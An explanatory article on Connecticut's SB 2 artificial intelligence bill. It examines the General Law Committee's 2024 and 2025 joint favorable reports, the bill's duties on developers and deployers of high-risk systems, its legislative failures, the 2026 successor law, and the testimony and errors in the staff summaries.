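# Connecticut's SB 2 AI Bill: The General Law Committee's Joint Favorable Reports of 2024 and 2025

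## What a joint favorable report is and what SB 2 proposed

A joint favorable report summarizes a bill's purpose and the testimony from its public hearing. Committee staff in the Connecticut General Assembly, the state's legislature, write one after a committee approves a bill.

Senate Bill 2 (SB 2) would have regulated AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Its chief author, Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, co-chairs the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection. The committee approved one version in March 2024 and another in March 2025. The Senate passed both, but the House never voted on them because Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto each time. In 2026 Connecticut enacted a different AI law, whose rules on hiring software keep only part of what SB 2 proposed.

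### From committee bill to floor vote

Connecticut's legislative committees are joint, meaning that senators and representatives sit on them together and vote as one body. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote Tally Sheet* (2025) for SB 2 lists 22 members of the General Law Committee, seven from the Senate and fifteen from the House.

According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2025), SB 2 reached the committee as a proposal on 8 January 2025. The committee voted on 22 January to draft it in full, and the resulting bill, LCO 5014, went to a public hearing on 26 February. On 21 March the committee voted to replace that text with new wording, LCO 6685. This kind of vote is called a joint favorable substitute. The Legislative Commissioners' Office then reviewed the draft, the legislature's research and fiscal offices received it for analysis, and the bill went onto the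 Senate calendar on 9 April. The printed bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins with the committee's formal one-sentence recommendation that the substitute "ought to pass".

The staff summary is separate from that recommendation, though people who follow the legislature sometimes use one name for both. For instance, the Connecticut Nurses Association's *Legislative Update* (2024) uses "joint favorable report" for the committee's act of approval.

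The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), the General Law Committee's summary, is dated 4 April 2025 and names Betsy Francolino as its compiler. The committee had voted two weeks earlier, when members had the hearing and the filed letters to go on. The report could therefore help only later readers, such as the senators who debated the bill in May.

Two more committees approved SB 2 before it reached the Senate floor, Judiciary on 6 May 2025 and Appropriations on 12 May. Neither wrote its own summary. The Judiciary Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) and the Appropriations Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) refer the reader to the General Law report under many headings. Both give 26 February, the date of General Law's hearing, as their hearing date.

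A search found no copy of the General Law Committee's 2024 report, so the sources for that year are the bill's text, the vote records and the testimony filed for the hearing of 29 February 2024.

### The parts of the report

The 2025 report is 18 pages long and opens with a disclaimer, which says that staff prepare the document to inform legislators and that it "does not represent the intent of the General Assembly or either chamber thereof". When a statute's wording is unclear, courts may look to its history for what lawmakers meant, and the disclaimer is probably meant to warn against using a staff summary as evidence of that.

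The report next lists the bill's sponsors: the committee itself and 37 legislators, including 23 of the 36 state senators. It then gives the reasons for the bill, a note on the substitute language, the responses of state agencies, and the testimony in support and in opposition. Between support and opposition, the SB 2 report also has a "general comments" section, mostly for witnesses who wanted changes.

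The reasons for the bill read as advocacy, with phrases such as "our state" and "our commitment", and in places they describe the bill loosely. For example, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's report, a company that reports a problem with its system and fixes it promptly faces no penalty. The hearing text was stricter. Outside a one-year grace period, a company could use this as a defense only if it had found the violation through red-teaming, an exercise to provoke and identify a system's bad behavior. It then had 60 days to cure the violation and show the attorney general that it had mitigated any harm. It also had to comply with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, and it bore the burden of proof.

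The note on substitute language is also thin, with a single sentence explaining that the new wording clarifies terms and definitions. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025) points to substantive changes that narrowed the bill, which a legislator relying on the report alone would have missed. The hearing text treated a system as high-risk if it made or substantially shaped an important decision once in use, while the substitute required that to be the system's intended function. The hearing text also covered decisions "with respect to" employment and education, including automated task allocation and software that detects student cheating. The analysis refers instead to "access to" employment and education, and its examples include neither use.

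### Duties for developers and deployers

The bill mainly concerned high-risk AI systems, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision significantly affects a Connecticut resident in employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, legal services, essential government services or health care. The 2025 hearing text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), placed duties on developers, who build or substantially modify an AI system, and on deployers, who use a high-risk one. The 2025 text added integrators, who put another company's system into their own product.

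All of them had to use reasonable care to protect residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. "Reasonable care" is an open-ended standard, so the bill made it more predictable by tying it to specific tasks. A company that had completed those tasks had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in any case the attorney general brought, which meant the attorney general needed evidence to overcome the presumption.

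For developers the tasks were mostly about information. They had to give deployers:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful uses
- summaries of the types of training data
- the system's known limitations, including risks of discrimination
- an account of how they had tested it and what they had done about bias
- what a deployer needed for its own impact assessment

Developers also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and of how they managed the risks. They did not have to disclose trade secrets.

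Deployers had to run a risk management program and complete a written impact assessment of each high-risk system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its input data and outputs, its performance metrics, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and the plans for monitoring. Deployers had to keep these records for at least three years after they last used the system. They also had to check every year that the system was not causing discrimination.

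Under the 2025 text, a deployer using a high-risk system in a decision about a person would have had to tell the person beforehand that it was using the system, for what purpose and for what kind of decision. If the decision went against the person, the deployer would have had to give the main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of the data. The person could have examined and corrected that data, but could have appealed only if the decision rested on inaccurate personal data. The appeal would have included human review if technically feasible. An applicant rejected unfairly but on accurate data would therefore have had an explanation but no appeal under the bill.

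Only the attorney general could enforce these duties. Both hearing texts ruled out a private right of action, which would have let affected people sue under the bill. Both also had a cure provision, which required the attorney general, for the first year, to give a company 60 days to fix any violation that could be fixed. After that year, the attorney general could decide whether to offer this chance, based on factors such as the number of violations, the size of the company and the likelihood of public injury.

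The 2024 hearing text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had the same framework as its successor but differed on several points.

| | 2024 hearing text (LCO 1489) | 2025 hearing text (LCO 5014) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the main duties | 1 July 2025 | 1 October 2026 |
| AI's part in the decision | Makes it, or is a "controlling factor" | Makes it, or is a "substantial factor" |
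| Impact assessment | At deployment and after a substantial modification | The same, and at least once a year |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, with a statement of the right to opt out |
| Rights after an adverse decision | None | Explanation, correction of data, limited appeal |
| Deployer's report to the attorney general | After any algorithmic discrimination, actual or likely | Only if at least 1,000 consumers have suffered it |
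| Legal claims under other laws | No clause preserving them | Expressly preserved |

The later bill thus gave individual applicants stronger protections but had weaker reporting requirements. It was also longer, at 62 pages against 37, largely because of provisions outside its core. One section would have created a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies test AI systems while exempt from certain rules. Others would have set up a Connecticut AI Academy with online courses, a computing cluster for health research, and AI training for state employees. The bill would also have made it a crime to spread synthetic intimate images of a person. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the offense in the substitute bill was a misdemeanor if the sender spread the image to one person and a felony if the sender used certain electronic means to spread it to more than one.

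Both the 2024 and 2025 texts had separate rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The 2024 text would have placed a broad duty of care on developers of these systems to protect against harms that included deceptive trade practices and violations of intellectual property rights. The 2025 text replaced that duty with documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models and a requirement to mark synthetic content.

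### "Unjustified" and "unlawful" discrimination

Most of these duties depend on what counts as algorithmic discrimination, and the two hearing texts defined it differently. The Connecticut General Assembly's 2024 text defined it as any condition in which an automated decision tool "materially increases the risk of any unjustified differential treatment or impact" against people on protected grounds. The 2025 text defined it as any use of an AI system that "results in any unlawful differential treatment or impact". Under the 2024 definition, an increased risk of unjustified treatment or impact was enough, but the 2025 definition required that the treatment or impact actually occur and break existing law.

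A made-up case shows the difference. An employer buys software that scores résumés and rejects everyone below a cut-off, with no human review. The software marks applicants down for gaps in employment. In a trial on old applications, it passes 60 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women. The employment gaps turn out to be unrelated to job performance.

Under the 2024 definition, the trial run is enough to establish algorithmic discrimination, because the tool raises the risk of a difference between the sexes that nothing about the job justifies, even though the employer hasn't rejected anyone yet. Under the 2025 definition, there is no algorithmic discrimination until the employer uses the tool and it disadvantages women. Someone must then show that the disparity is illegal. American employment law treats some unintended disparities as discrimination, but it lets an employer defend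 a practice as job-related and necessary to the business. That defense would probably fail here, so both definitions would eventually cover the tool.

If employment gaps did instead predict performance, but only slightly, an employer who could prove business necessity would be outside the 2025 definition. Under the 2024 wording, the attorney general could still argue that a slight gain in accuracy did not justify a difference of 15 percentage points. The 2024 wording was broader but less certain, because the hearing text did not define "unjustified".

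The two texts were closer on the duty of care than their definitions suggest. Both required a company to guard against foreseeable *risks* of discrimination, so an employer who ignored the trial run would have risked violating either version. They differed more on reporting. If the employer discovered that the tool had illegally screened out 300 women, the 2024 text required a report to the attorney general within 90 days, but the 2025 text did not, because 300 is below its threshold of 1,000.

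The protected grounds also differed. The 2024 definition named "limited proficiency in the English language", so it covered a tool that marked applicants down for imperfect English without justification. The 2025 definition relied on the classes that state and federal law already protect. Connecticut's employment discrimination statute lists national origin and ancestry but not English proficiency, so an applicant would have had to connect the penalty to one of the listed grounds.

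The wording changed between the two sessions. LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00002 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the committee's 2024 substitute still had "unjustified". The committee's 2025 substitute kept "unlawful". At least one witness, David Deroches of the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information, told the committee in 2025 that the new definition was too narrow and that the previous year's was better.

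### Two failures in the House

The committee approved the bill on 12 March 2024 by 22 votes to 0, with one member absent. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows eight Republicans among the 22. On 24 April the Senate passed an amended version by 24 to 12, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024).

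The House Speaker, Matt Ritter, then had to decide whether to call a vote on a bill that the governor of his own party disliked. "We're stuck between him and the governor," Ritter said of Maroney (Connecticut Public, 2024). Ritter was open to calling the bill unless the administration said outright that Lamont would veto it. Lamont said he would, and the House did not take up the bill before its session ended on 8 May, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) from CBIA, the state's main business association. Lamont's reasons were that the bill might stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier among the states, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024).

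The committee vote in 2025 was closer, 17 to 4 with one member absent. Lamont's objections had not changed, and the economic development commissioner had presented the administration's case to the committee at the hearing. To win over Republicans and the governor, Maroney cut the bill on 14 May, the day of the Senate vote. According to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*, Maroney first rewrote two key sections on algorithmic discrimination to offer companies incentives instead of mandates, then removed both sections hours before the vote. The Senate passed the remaining bill 32 to 4.

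The witnesses in the joint favorable report were discussing LCO 5014. The committee then approved LCO 6685, and the Senate removed central provisions that the witnesses had argued over and passed the amended bill.

The cuts won votes in the Senate, but the bill still failed. Lamont seemed more open to the revised version the next morning, as Government Technology reported, but he later threatened a veto again out of concern for the state's technology sector, and the House left the bill on its calendar. In the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), Maroney's office blamed the veto threat for the bill's failure. The legislature did pass two of the bill's less disputed ideas in 2025, a ban on deepfake "revenge porn" and money for AI education, as CT Mirror (2025) noted in July.

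### Public Act 26-15

International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* reports that Maroney's third attempt, Senate Bill 5, succeeded after a deal with Lamont made passage in the House possible. The House passed it 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). It became Public Act 26-15 on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026).

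Much of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) deals with subjects that were not central to SB 2, including safeguards for users of companion chatbots and protection for employees who report catastrophic risks at developers of the largest AI models. The act keeps SB 2's AI Academy but reduces the sandbox to a plan, which the economic development commissioner must develop and then follow with recommendations by January 2028.

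The act's employment sections keep SB 2's requirements that developers of high-risk systems give information to deployers and that deployers give notice before a decision. From 1 October 2027, an employer that uses an automated tool as a substantial factor in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal must first give the person a written notice. The notice must name the tool and its purpose, the categories and sources of personal data, and how the tool will assess that data. The sections do not require reasonable care, a risk management program or an impact assessment, and they give no right to an explanation, a correction or an appeal. They do not cover lending, housing, insurance or health care. As under SB 2, only the attorney general can enforce them.

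The act addresses discrimination by amending the state's existing employment law, without adding a definition of algorithmic discrimination. Since 1 October 2026, an employer facing a discrimination complaint cannot use its reliance on an automated tool as a defense. The state's human rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how well and how recently it did so, and how it responded to the results. In the résumé case, a woman rejected by the software could bring a complaint under that law, and the 15-point gap in the trial run could become evidence against the employer.

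## Who testified and how the reports sort them

The 2025 joint favorable report covers 67 witnesses, nine of whom represented state agencies. The report lists 16 of the others under support, 12 under opposition and 30 under "general comments". The table follows the headings of the Connecticut General Assembly's report and counts each signer of a joint letter separately.

| Section and heading | Number | Witnesses |
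|---|---|---|
| State agencies | 9 | Departments of Labor, Administrative Services, and Economic and Community Development; Offices of Policy and Management, Workforce Strategy, and Chief Public Defender; Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities; Freedom of Information Commission; Commission on Women, Children, Seniors, Equity and Opportunity |
| Support: legislators | 8 | Representative Delany; Senators Looney, Duff, Anwar, Hochadel, Maher, Maroney and Miller |
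| Support: others | 8 | Vahid Behzadan of the University of New Haven; Connecticut Voices for Children; Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association; soEasie.com; VRSim (two employees); Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC); one individual |
| Comments: civil rights | 2 | ACLU of Connecticut; NAACP of Connecticut |
| Comments: tech industry | 3 | Accenture; Workday; Business Software Alliance (BSA) |
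| Comments: insurance | 4 | Three associations of property and casualty insurers; Connecticut Association of Health Plans |
| Comments: medical | 3 | Yale New Haven Health; Hartford HealthCare; one individual |
| Comments: regional | 2 | Connecticut River Valley Chamber of Commerce; Western Connecticut Council of Governments |
| Comments: seniors | 2 | AARP Connecticut; LeadingAge Connecticut |
| Comments: think tanks | 3 | Consumer Reports; Future of Privacy Forum; Center for Democracy & Technology |
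| Comments: labor unions | 3 | Connecticut AFL-CIO; AFSCME Council 4; AFT |
| Comments: creatives | 1 | A fiction author |
| Comments: others | 7 | CBIA; Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information; CT Realtors; New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association; Connecticut Retail Network; Yale University; Connecticut Conference of Independent Colleges |
| Opposition: hospitals | 4 | Connecticut Hospital Association; Connecticut Children's; Middlesex Health; Trinity Health |
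| Opposition: medical devices and research | 1 | AdvaMed |
| Opposition: think tanks | 4 | Yankee Institute; Chamber of Progress; State Privacy and Security Coalition; R Street Institute |
| Opposition: others | 3 | American Staffing Association; Connecticut Bankers Association; one anonymous person |

These numbers are a poor measure of support for each position. The seven senators submitted two nearly identical letters, and all eight legislators were already sponsors of the bill. The three associations of property and casualty insurers filed identical testimony. The headings can also mislead. All three witnesses under "tech industry" are in the comments section, while two industry groups that opposed the bill, Chamber of Progress and the State Privacy and Security Coalition, appear under "think tanks".

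For 2024 there is only a partial list of ten pieces of testimony, drawn from letters and one account of the hearing:

- **In support:** State Comptroller Sean Scanlon, whose letter the Connecticut Office of the State Comptroller (2024) published, and Gillespie, who wrote for the girls' leadership nonprofit LiveGirl in favor of the section on synthetic intimate images.
- **For a stronger bill:** the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), which criticized the "controlling factor" test, and Consumer Reports.
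- **With concerns:** the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), and the state hospital association. CBIA's *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) adds the technology trade group TechNet, the State Privacy and Security Coalition and CBIA itself.
- **From state government:** Raymond and Casey (2024), in *Joint Testimony of Mark Raymond and Doug Casey*, who suggested changes to the sections on state agencies and broadband.

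The LiveGirl and Consumer Reports items are undated, but their content fits the 2024 bill. Gillespie expected to graduate in spring 2025, and Consumer Reports used the term "automated decision tools", which comes from the 2024 definition of algorithmic discrimination.

### Labels and hard cases

In the 2025 report, staff gave most witnesses under "general comments" a short label. They did not define the labels, but the entries show roughly what they mean:

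- "Supports if amended" (three witnesses): the witness would back the bill if the committee made certain changes.
- "Opposes unless amended" (one witness): the witness was against the bill as written but open to endorsing a changed version.
- "Requesting amendments" (eight witnesses): the witness proposed changes, with or without a position on the whole bill.
- "Requesting exemption" (six witnesses): the witness wanted the rules not to apply to its own industry or to small businesses.

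Of the other twelve, six have the label "general comments", one has "requesting additional legislation" and five have none.

The labels do not show whether a witness wanted more regulation or less. "Requesting amendments" covers AFT, a teachers' union that wanted to add a private right of action, and the New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association, which wanted to remove people's right to see the data behind an adverse decision. Judging by the summaries, at least nine of the 30 commenters wanted stronger protections, and about ten wanted lighter rules or an exemption.

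Staff also applied the labels unevenly. Consumer Reports (2025) headed its letter "Support if Amended", but staff labeled it "requesting amendments". The ACLU of Connecticut said publicly that it "supports S.B. 2" while urging legislators to strengthen the bill, and staff labeled the group "supports if amended".

The reports place some witnesses with almost the same position in different sections. Yale New Haven Health is listed under comments and the Connecticut Hospital Association under opposition, though both asked for a health care exemption. Staff quote Yale New Haven Health as arguing that the bill reached "practically every use of AI in healthcare", a phrase that also appears in Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That letter also states that the association "opposes the bill". A year earlier, in Connecticut Hospital Association's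 *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the association said only that it "has concerns", although it already called the bill "unworkable" for health care and asked for an exemption.

The NAACP opposed the bill unless the committee amended it, yet it is listed under comments. AdvaMed, the medical device trade group, is listed under opposition, though the summary of its testimony mentions only an interest in the bill and requests for two more exemptions. The support section also includes witnesses who asked for changes. EPIC's *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) is there, even though EPIC sent the committee suggested amendments. So is Rock Vitale of soEasie.com, who asked for a small-business exemption. CBIA and the Connecticut River Valley Chamber also asked for one, but they are listed under comments.

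The letters' file names probably explain the sorting. Each entry in the report links to a letter on the legislature's website, and some file names include the word "Supports" or "Opposes". Witnesses from outside the agencies filed 53 letters. All 11 in the support section have "Supports" in their file names, all 12 in the opposition section have "Opposes", and the 30 under comments have neither. AdvaMed's file name includes "Opposes", and the NAACP's includes neither word.

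Witnesses may have chosen the tags themselves. The ACLU of Connecticut (2025) directed people to an online form for written testimony, which may have asked for their position, though no source confirms this. If it did, the sections record the positions witnesses selected, and staff did not have to interpret the letters.

The reports put agencies in their own section whatever their position, so the list of opponents leaves out the governor's administration. Daniel O'Keefe, the economic development commissioner, argued that the bill's first ten sections, which contained the rules for AI companies, would harm the economy. His file has no tag, and staff describe his testimony as a comment, but reporters treated it as opposition. *Business, industry groups raise concerns about CT’s efforts to regulate artificial intelligence* (Krechevsky, 2025) described O'Keefe as opposing parts of the bill and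 supporting others. *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes* (Miller, 2025) counted the governor among the bill's main opponents. The administration's opposition was arguably the most important at the hearing, because Lamont's veto threat later stopped the bill.

### Errors and omissions in the summaries

The clearest error is in the entry for Workday, which sells human resources software. It begins with Workday's support for the bill's framework, then names Accenture four times as the source of the comments and requests. One request is for a narrower definition of "substantial factor". The requests are almost certainly Workday's, because Accenture took no position on the bill, according to the entry just above.

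A smaller slip is in the Consumer Reports entry, where staff refer to consumers' "right to repeal". The letter has "right to appeal".

More seriously, the five proposals that staff list in the same entry leave out Consumer Reports' challenge to the bill's central mechanism. The organization asked the committee to replace the duty of reasonable care with a ban on selling or using high-risk systems that discriminate. Failing that, it wanted to remove the rebuttable presumption, which protected companies that had completed the required tasks. Staff also report that Consumer Reports wanted people to receive relevant information before a decision. The bill already required a notice at that stage, but Consumer Reports wanted a fuller one that explained which personal traits the system measures, how it measures them and why they matter to the decision.

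In the hospital entry, staff treat four organizations' letters as nearly identical and attribute to all of them the complaint that the bill is "not appropriately tailored". That phrase does not appear in the letter on the Connecticut Hospital Association's website. Staff also left out the association's statement that the wording of the health care exceptions was "insufficient, confusing, vague", which would have helped explain an apparent contradiction in the report. LeadingAge Connecticut, which represents providers of care for older people, thanked the committee for exempting organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Hospitals are generally covered by HIPAA too, yet they complained that the bill reached nearly every use of AI in health care.

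Other summaries are accurate but thin. The one for the Connecticut River Valley Chamber gives the group's main request, an exemption for small businesses from the first ten sections. It omits the warning in Connecticut River Valley Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the bill could weaken competition and harm consumers. CBIA gets two sentences, but CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025) names eight sections the group supported and gives detailed objections to the rules on hiring software. Staff mention seven recommendations from Yale University but describe none of them. They link to the letters, so the report is more useful as an index to the testimony than as a substitute for it.

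The report is also a poor record of the hearing. Miller reported that the session covered several bills and lasted more than six hours, and that Maroney questioned nearly every witness on SB 2. When Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued that the bill addressed hypothetical harms, Maroney replied, "We are looking at actual harms," and pointed to housing discrimination. The report's entry for Thierer omits both the argument and Maroney's reply.

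### Who is missing

The report omits at least one speaker, Chris Gilrein of TechNet. Miller quoted him telling the committee that the bill risked burdening a young industry and exposing trade secrets. Since every entry links to a written submission, staff may have left out people who only spoke. Miller also listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, among the bill's backers, but it has no entry either. Miller's article is not fully reliable, because it states that Lamont vetoed the 2024 bill when he had only threatened to.

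The 2025 report does not list CCIA, which wrote to the committee in 2024, or the Consumer Technology Association, another large trade group. It also lists no leading AI laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, under its own name. Trade groups may have represented some of these laboratories. BSA's 2026 testimony lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday as members, but they may not have been members in February 2025.

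### What the agencies objected to

Five of the nine agencies belonged to Lamont's administration: labor, administrative services, economic development, workforce strategy, and policy and management. Of their witnesses, only O'Keefe disputed the rules on high-risk systems at any length. The other four mostly addressed the rest of the bill, which promoted AI through training, a regulatory sandbox and projects in state government. They argued that these provisions duplicated existing work or required money the agencies did not have.

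Labor Commissioner Dante Bartolomeo asked the committee to remove a requirement to add AI to workforce training, because the department does not train people directly. Another section would have required the department to tell people filing for unemployment benefits about the AI Academy. Bartolomeo warned that this would require changes to the online claims system, and that the governor's proposed budget did not cover the cost. Bartolomeo also questioned the start date of 1 July 2025. Kelli-Marie Vallieres, the state's chief workforce officer, objected that the bill relied on an existing technology training program that had spent its money and had, in effect, ended.

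Administrative Services Commissioner Michelle Gilman objected to the 2025 bill's procedure for testing AI in state government. Each agency would have reported possible uses of AI to Gilman's department, which would have approved or rejected pilot projects and then reported to the legislature. Gilman considered this a burden on top of existing reports and preferred to work on the quality of the state's data. The department had been more accommodating in 2024, when Raymond and Casey offered its support for combining a similar procedure with the technology report that state law already required.

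The longest list of concerns came from Scott Gaul, chief data officer at the Office of Policy and Management, who wrote the only agency letter tagged "Opposes". Gaul found the sandbox and the AI courses "overly prescriptive" and the proposed technology advisory board redundant. He said an existing state framework for responsible AI already covered the job of a proposed working group, and an existing partnership already provided the AI training the bill would have offered state employees. He also asked for privacy protections in a plan to build a "digital twin", a computer model of the state's population.

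Gaul, Gilman and O'Keefe also pointed the committee to a rival bill, SB 1249, which was Lamont's own AI proposal. According to Krechevsky, it would have created a venture fund for AI and quantum companies, released more state data for use in AI, and told several agencies to plan a sandbox together. Gaul wanted looser instructions for the sandbox, but he also complained that SB 2 lacked SB 1249's instructions on how agencies should study generative AI and protect privacy. Still, the complaints about missing money and duplicated work were specific and did not depend on a preference for the governor's bill.

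The remaining four agencies answer to their own commissions and were friendlier to the bill. The human rights commission and the commission on women, children, seniors, equity and opportunity supported it. The Freedom of Information Commission agreed with many of its consumer protections but wanted more public disclosure. The public defender's office was neutral except on the new crime of spreading synthetic intimate images. It asked the committee to delete that section as drafted, arguing that the language was vague and open to First Amendment challenge.

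Business groups supported several provisions that the administration's agencies did not want. CBIA backed the sandbox, the advisory board, the working group and the study of generative AI in state agencies, all of which Gaul had criticized.

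## The case for the bill and for a stronger one

Supporters of SB 2 argued that automated systems already help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, that some of these systems produce biased results, and that the people affected cannot see or contest this. They said disclosure, assessment and a right of appeal would help. The groups that called the bill too weak agreed about the problem but doubted that SB 2 as drafted would do enough about it.

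### The supporters' evidence

The letter from EPIC (2025), a privacy research group in Washington, has the most detail on how widely companies and governments use these systems. It cites press reports of AI wrongly denying people housing, loans, jobs and medical coverage, although the report on coverage concerns allegations in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. It also cites the organization TechTonic Justice, which found that AI decides some basic aspect of life for virtually all 92 million low-income Americans. Carmen Clarkin of Connecticut Voices for Children, a policy research group, noted that more than 30 states had passed or proposed AI legislation, which shows that legislators are concerned but not how often companies use AI. Neither EPIC nor Consumer Reports gave an example from Connecticut.

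On bias, Tanya Hughes, the director of the state's human rights commission, explained the usual cause. Developers train AI systems on data from the real world, which past discrimination has shaped, so a system can be biased without anyone intending it. Consumer Reports gave four specific cases:

- A résumé screener found that the best predictors of job performance were playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared.
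- A hiring test gave high scores for English to someone who answered only in German.
- A hospital algorithm meant to find the patients who would become sickest instead predicted who would spend the most on care, which put Black patients at a disadvantage.
- A tool for predicting sepsis was only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

The second and fourth cases involve inaccuracy, not discrimination. SB 2's duty of reasonable care covered only discrimination, so a tool that was equally unreliable for everyone could have complied with it.

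Consumer Reports accepted that existing civil rights and consumer laws apply to AI, but argued that cases are hard to bring because people rarely know that a company has used AI on them and cannot easily show how a "black box" reached its result. It also surveyed 2,022 American adults in May 2024. According to EPIC, 72 percent were uncomfortable with AI having a role in job interviews, 69 percent with landlords using it to screen tenants, and 66 percent with banks using it to decide on loans. Ninety-one percent would want a way to correct any wrong information that AI used in a decision about them. The survey shows public demand for the bill's notices and corrections, but it did not test whether they would work.

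The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association supported the bill largely because a clause preserved people's existing rights to sue. Its president, Alinor Sterling, gave the example that if a lending system discriminated by gender, a borrower could still sue under credit discrimination law, whatever the attorney general did under SB 2.

There was less evidence that SB 2's remedies would work. EPIC expected impact assessments to make companies think about risks and reduce them, but the one study it cited of a similar law was discouraging. New York City requires employers that use AI in hiring to have the system audited for bias each year, publish information about the audit and notify applicants. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports examined 391 employers and found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audit reports or notices. They attributed this partly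 to definitions that let employers decide for themselves whether the law applied, a weakness EPIC also saw in SB 2.

The Connecticut General Assembly's report identifies only one individual academic among its 67 witnesses, Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist at the University of New Haven. He thought the bill balanced consumer protection with innovation and was especially enthusiastic about its training programs, but he wanted it to specify how the state would pay for computing infrastructure. Yale and the state's independent colleges also submitted testimony, but as institutions worried about the cost of compliance. The known testimony from 2024 includes none from academics. Research on bias seems to have reached the committee mostly through footnotes in advocacy groups' testimony.

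### What the critics wanted added

Nine organizations signed a joint statement in 2025 that called SB 2 "a welcome step" and asked for eleven changes. The signers were the ACLU of Connecticut, the NAACP's state conference, Consumer Reports, EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Consumer Federation of America, the Hispanic Federation's state office, and two union organizations, AFT Connecticut and the Connecticut AFL-CIO. Seven of the nine have entries in the joint favorable report, but staff spread those entries across the support section and three labels under "general comments", so a reader could easily miss how much the groups agreed.

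The critics wanted the notice people receive before a decision to include more information than the hearing text required. AARP Connecticut wanted companies to explain beforehand how the system would reach its decision, who could see the person's data and whether the company could sell it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) had explained that people who know in advance how a tool will assess them can ask for an accommodation or a different process, which is especially important for people with disabilities. AARP and the ACLU also wanted the bill to cover decisions about disability accommodations.

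Consumer Reports saw no reason to exempt organizations covered by HIPAA, and wanted insurers to follow SB 2 until the insurance commissioner adopted similar rules. Consumer Reports and EPIC both objected to letting a company refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer", arguing that consumers can judge this for themselves and choose not to appeal. EPIC also wanted people to be able to appeal any decision they thought unfair, even if the data was accurate.

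David McGuire of the ACLU argued that the bill required companies to complete an impact assessment but not to fix any discrimination it revealed. He somewhat overstated this, because the version of the bill at the hearing also required reasonable care and a program to mitigate foreseeable risks. But no provision required a company to stop using a system as soon as an assessment found bias, and the presumption of reasonable care could still protect the company.

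EPIC, like Consumer Reports, preferred an outright ban on discriminatory systems. Both worried that the duty of reasonable care would confuse courts and undermine existing protections. For example, an employer might comply with SB 2 while violating employment law, and a jury would have to make sense of both. The clause that Sterling praised partly addressed this concern by limiting the presumption to the attorney general's cases under SB 2, but it could not guarantee that judges and juries would keep the two standards separate.

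The critics also thought enforcement was too weak. Consumer Reports wanted no cure provision, since an attorney general can already drop a case that no longer seems worthwhile. EPIC accepted the mandatory 60-day cure period for the first year as a reasonable compromise. But it wanted to remove the attorney general's power to offer one after that, because companies might delay complying in the hope of getting it.

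EPIC, Consumer Reports and AFT all asked for a private right of action. EPIC argued that companies know attorneys general lack the staff to pursue every violation, so some will risk breaking the law. The bill's clause preserving existing rights would still have let a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under other laws, but not over a missing notice or explanation that only SB 2 required.

Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, wanted AI in public work to be a mandatory subject of collective bargaining, which would oblige the state to negotiate over it with its employees' unions. He also asked for a joint labor-management committee to oversee AI training for state employees. AFSCME Council 4, which represents 30,000 workers, endorsed his testimony. The allies disagreed about the bill's AI working group, which Hawthorne wanted to restructure so that public interests had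 as much say as companies. EPIC praised the group's membership as "fair and balanced".

Despite their complaints about SB 2, the critics preferred it to the governor's alternative, SB 1249. In a March 2025 letter on the website of the Consumer Federation of America (2025), a coalition urged legislators to oppose SB 1249, saying it did little to protect residents from discriminatory and unproven AI tools.

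### How a résumé screener could escape the rules

The hearing text's definition of a high-risk system made an exception for any "narrow procedural task." EPIC and Consumer Reports both warned that this exception could exclude software the bill was clearly meant to cover.

The definition had two groups of exceptions. One covered everyday tools such as spreadsheets and spam filters, but only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The other covered systems intended for narrow procedural tasks, even if they were a substantial factor in such a decision, and excluded only systems meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person had already completed.

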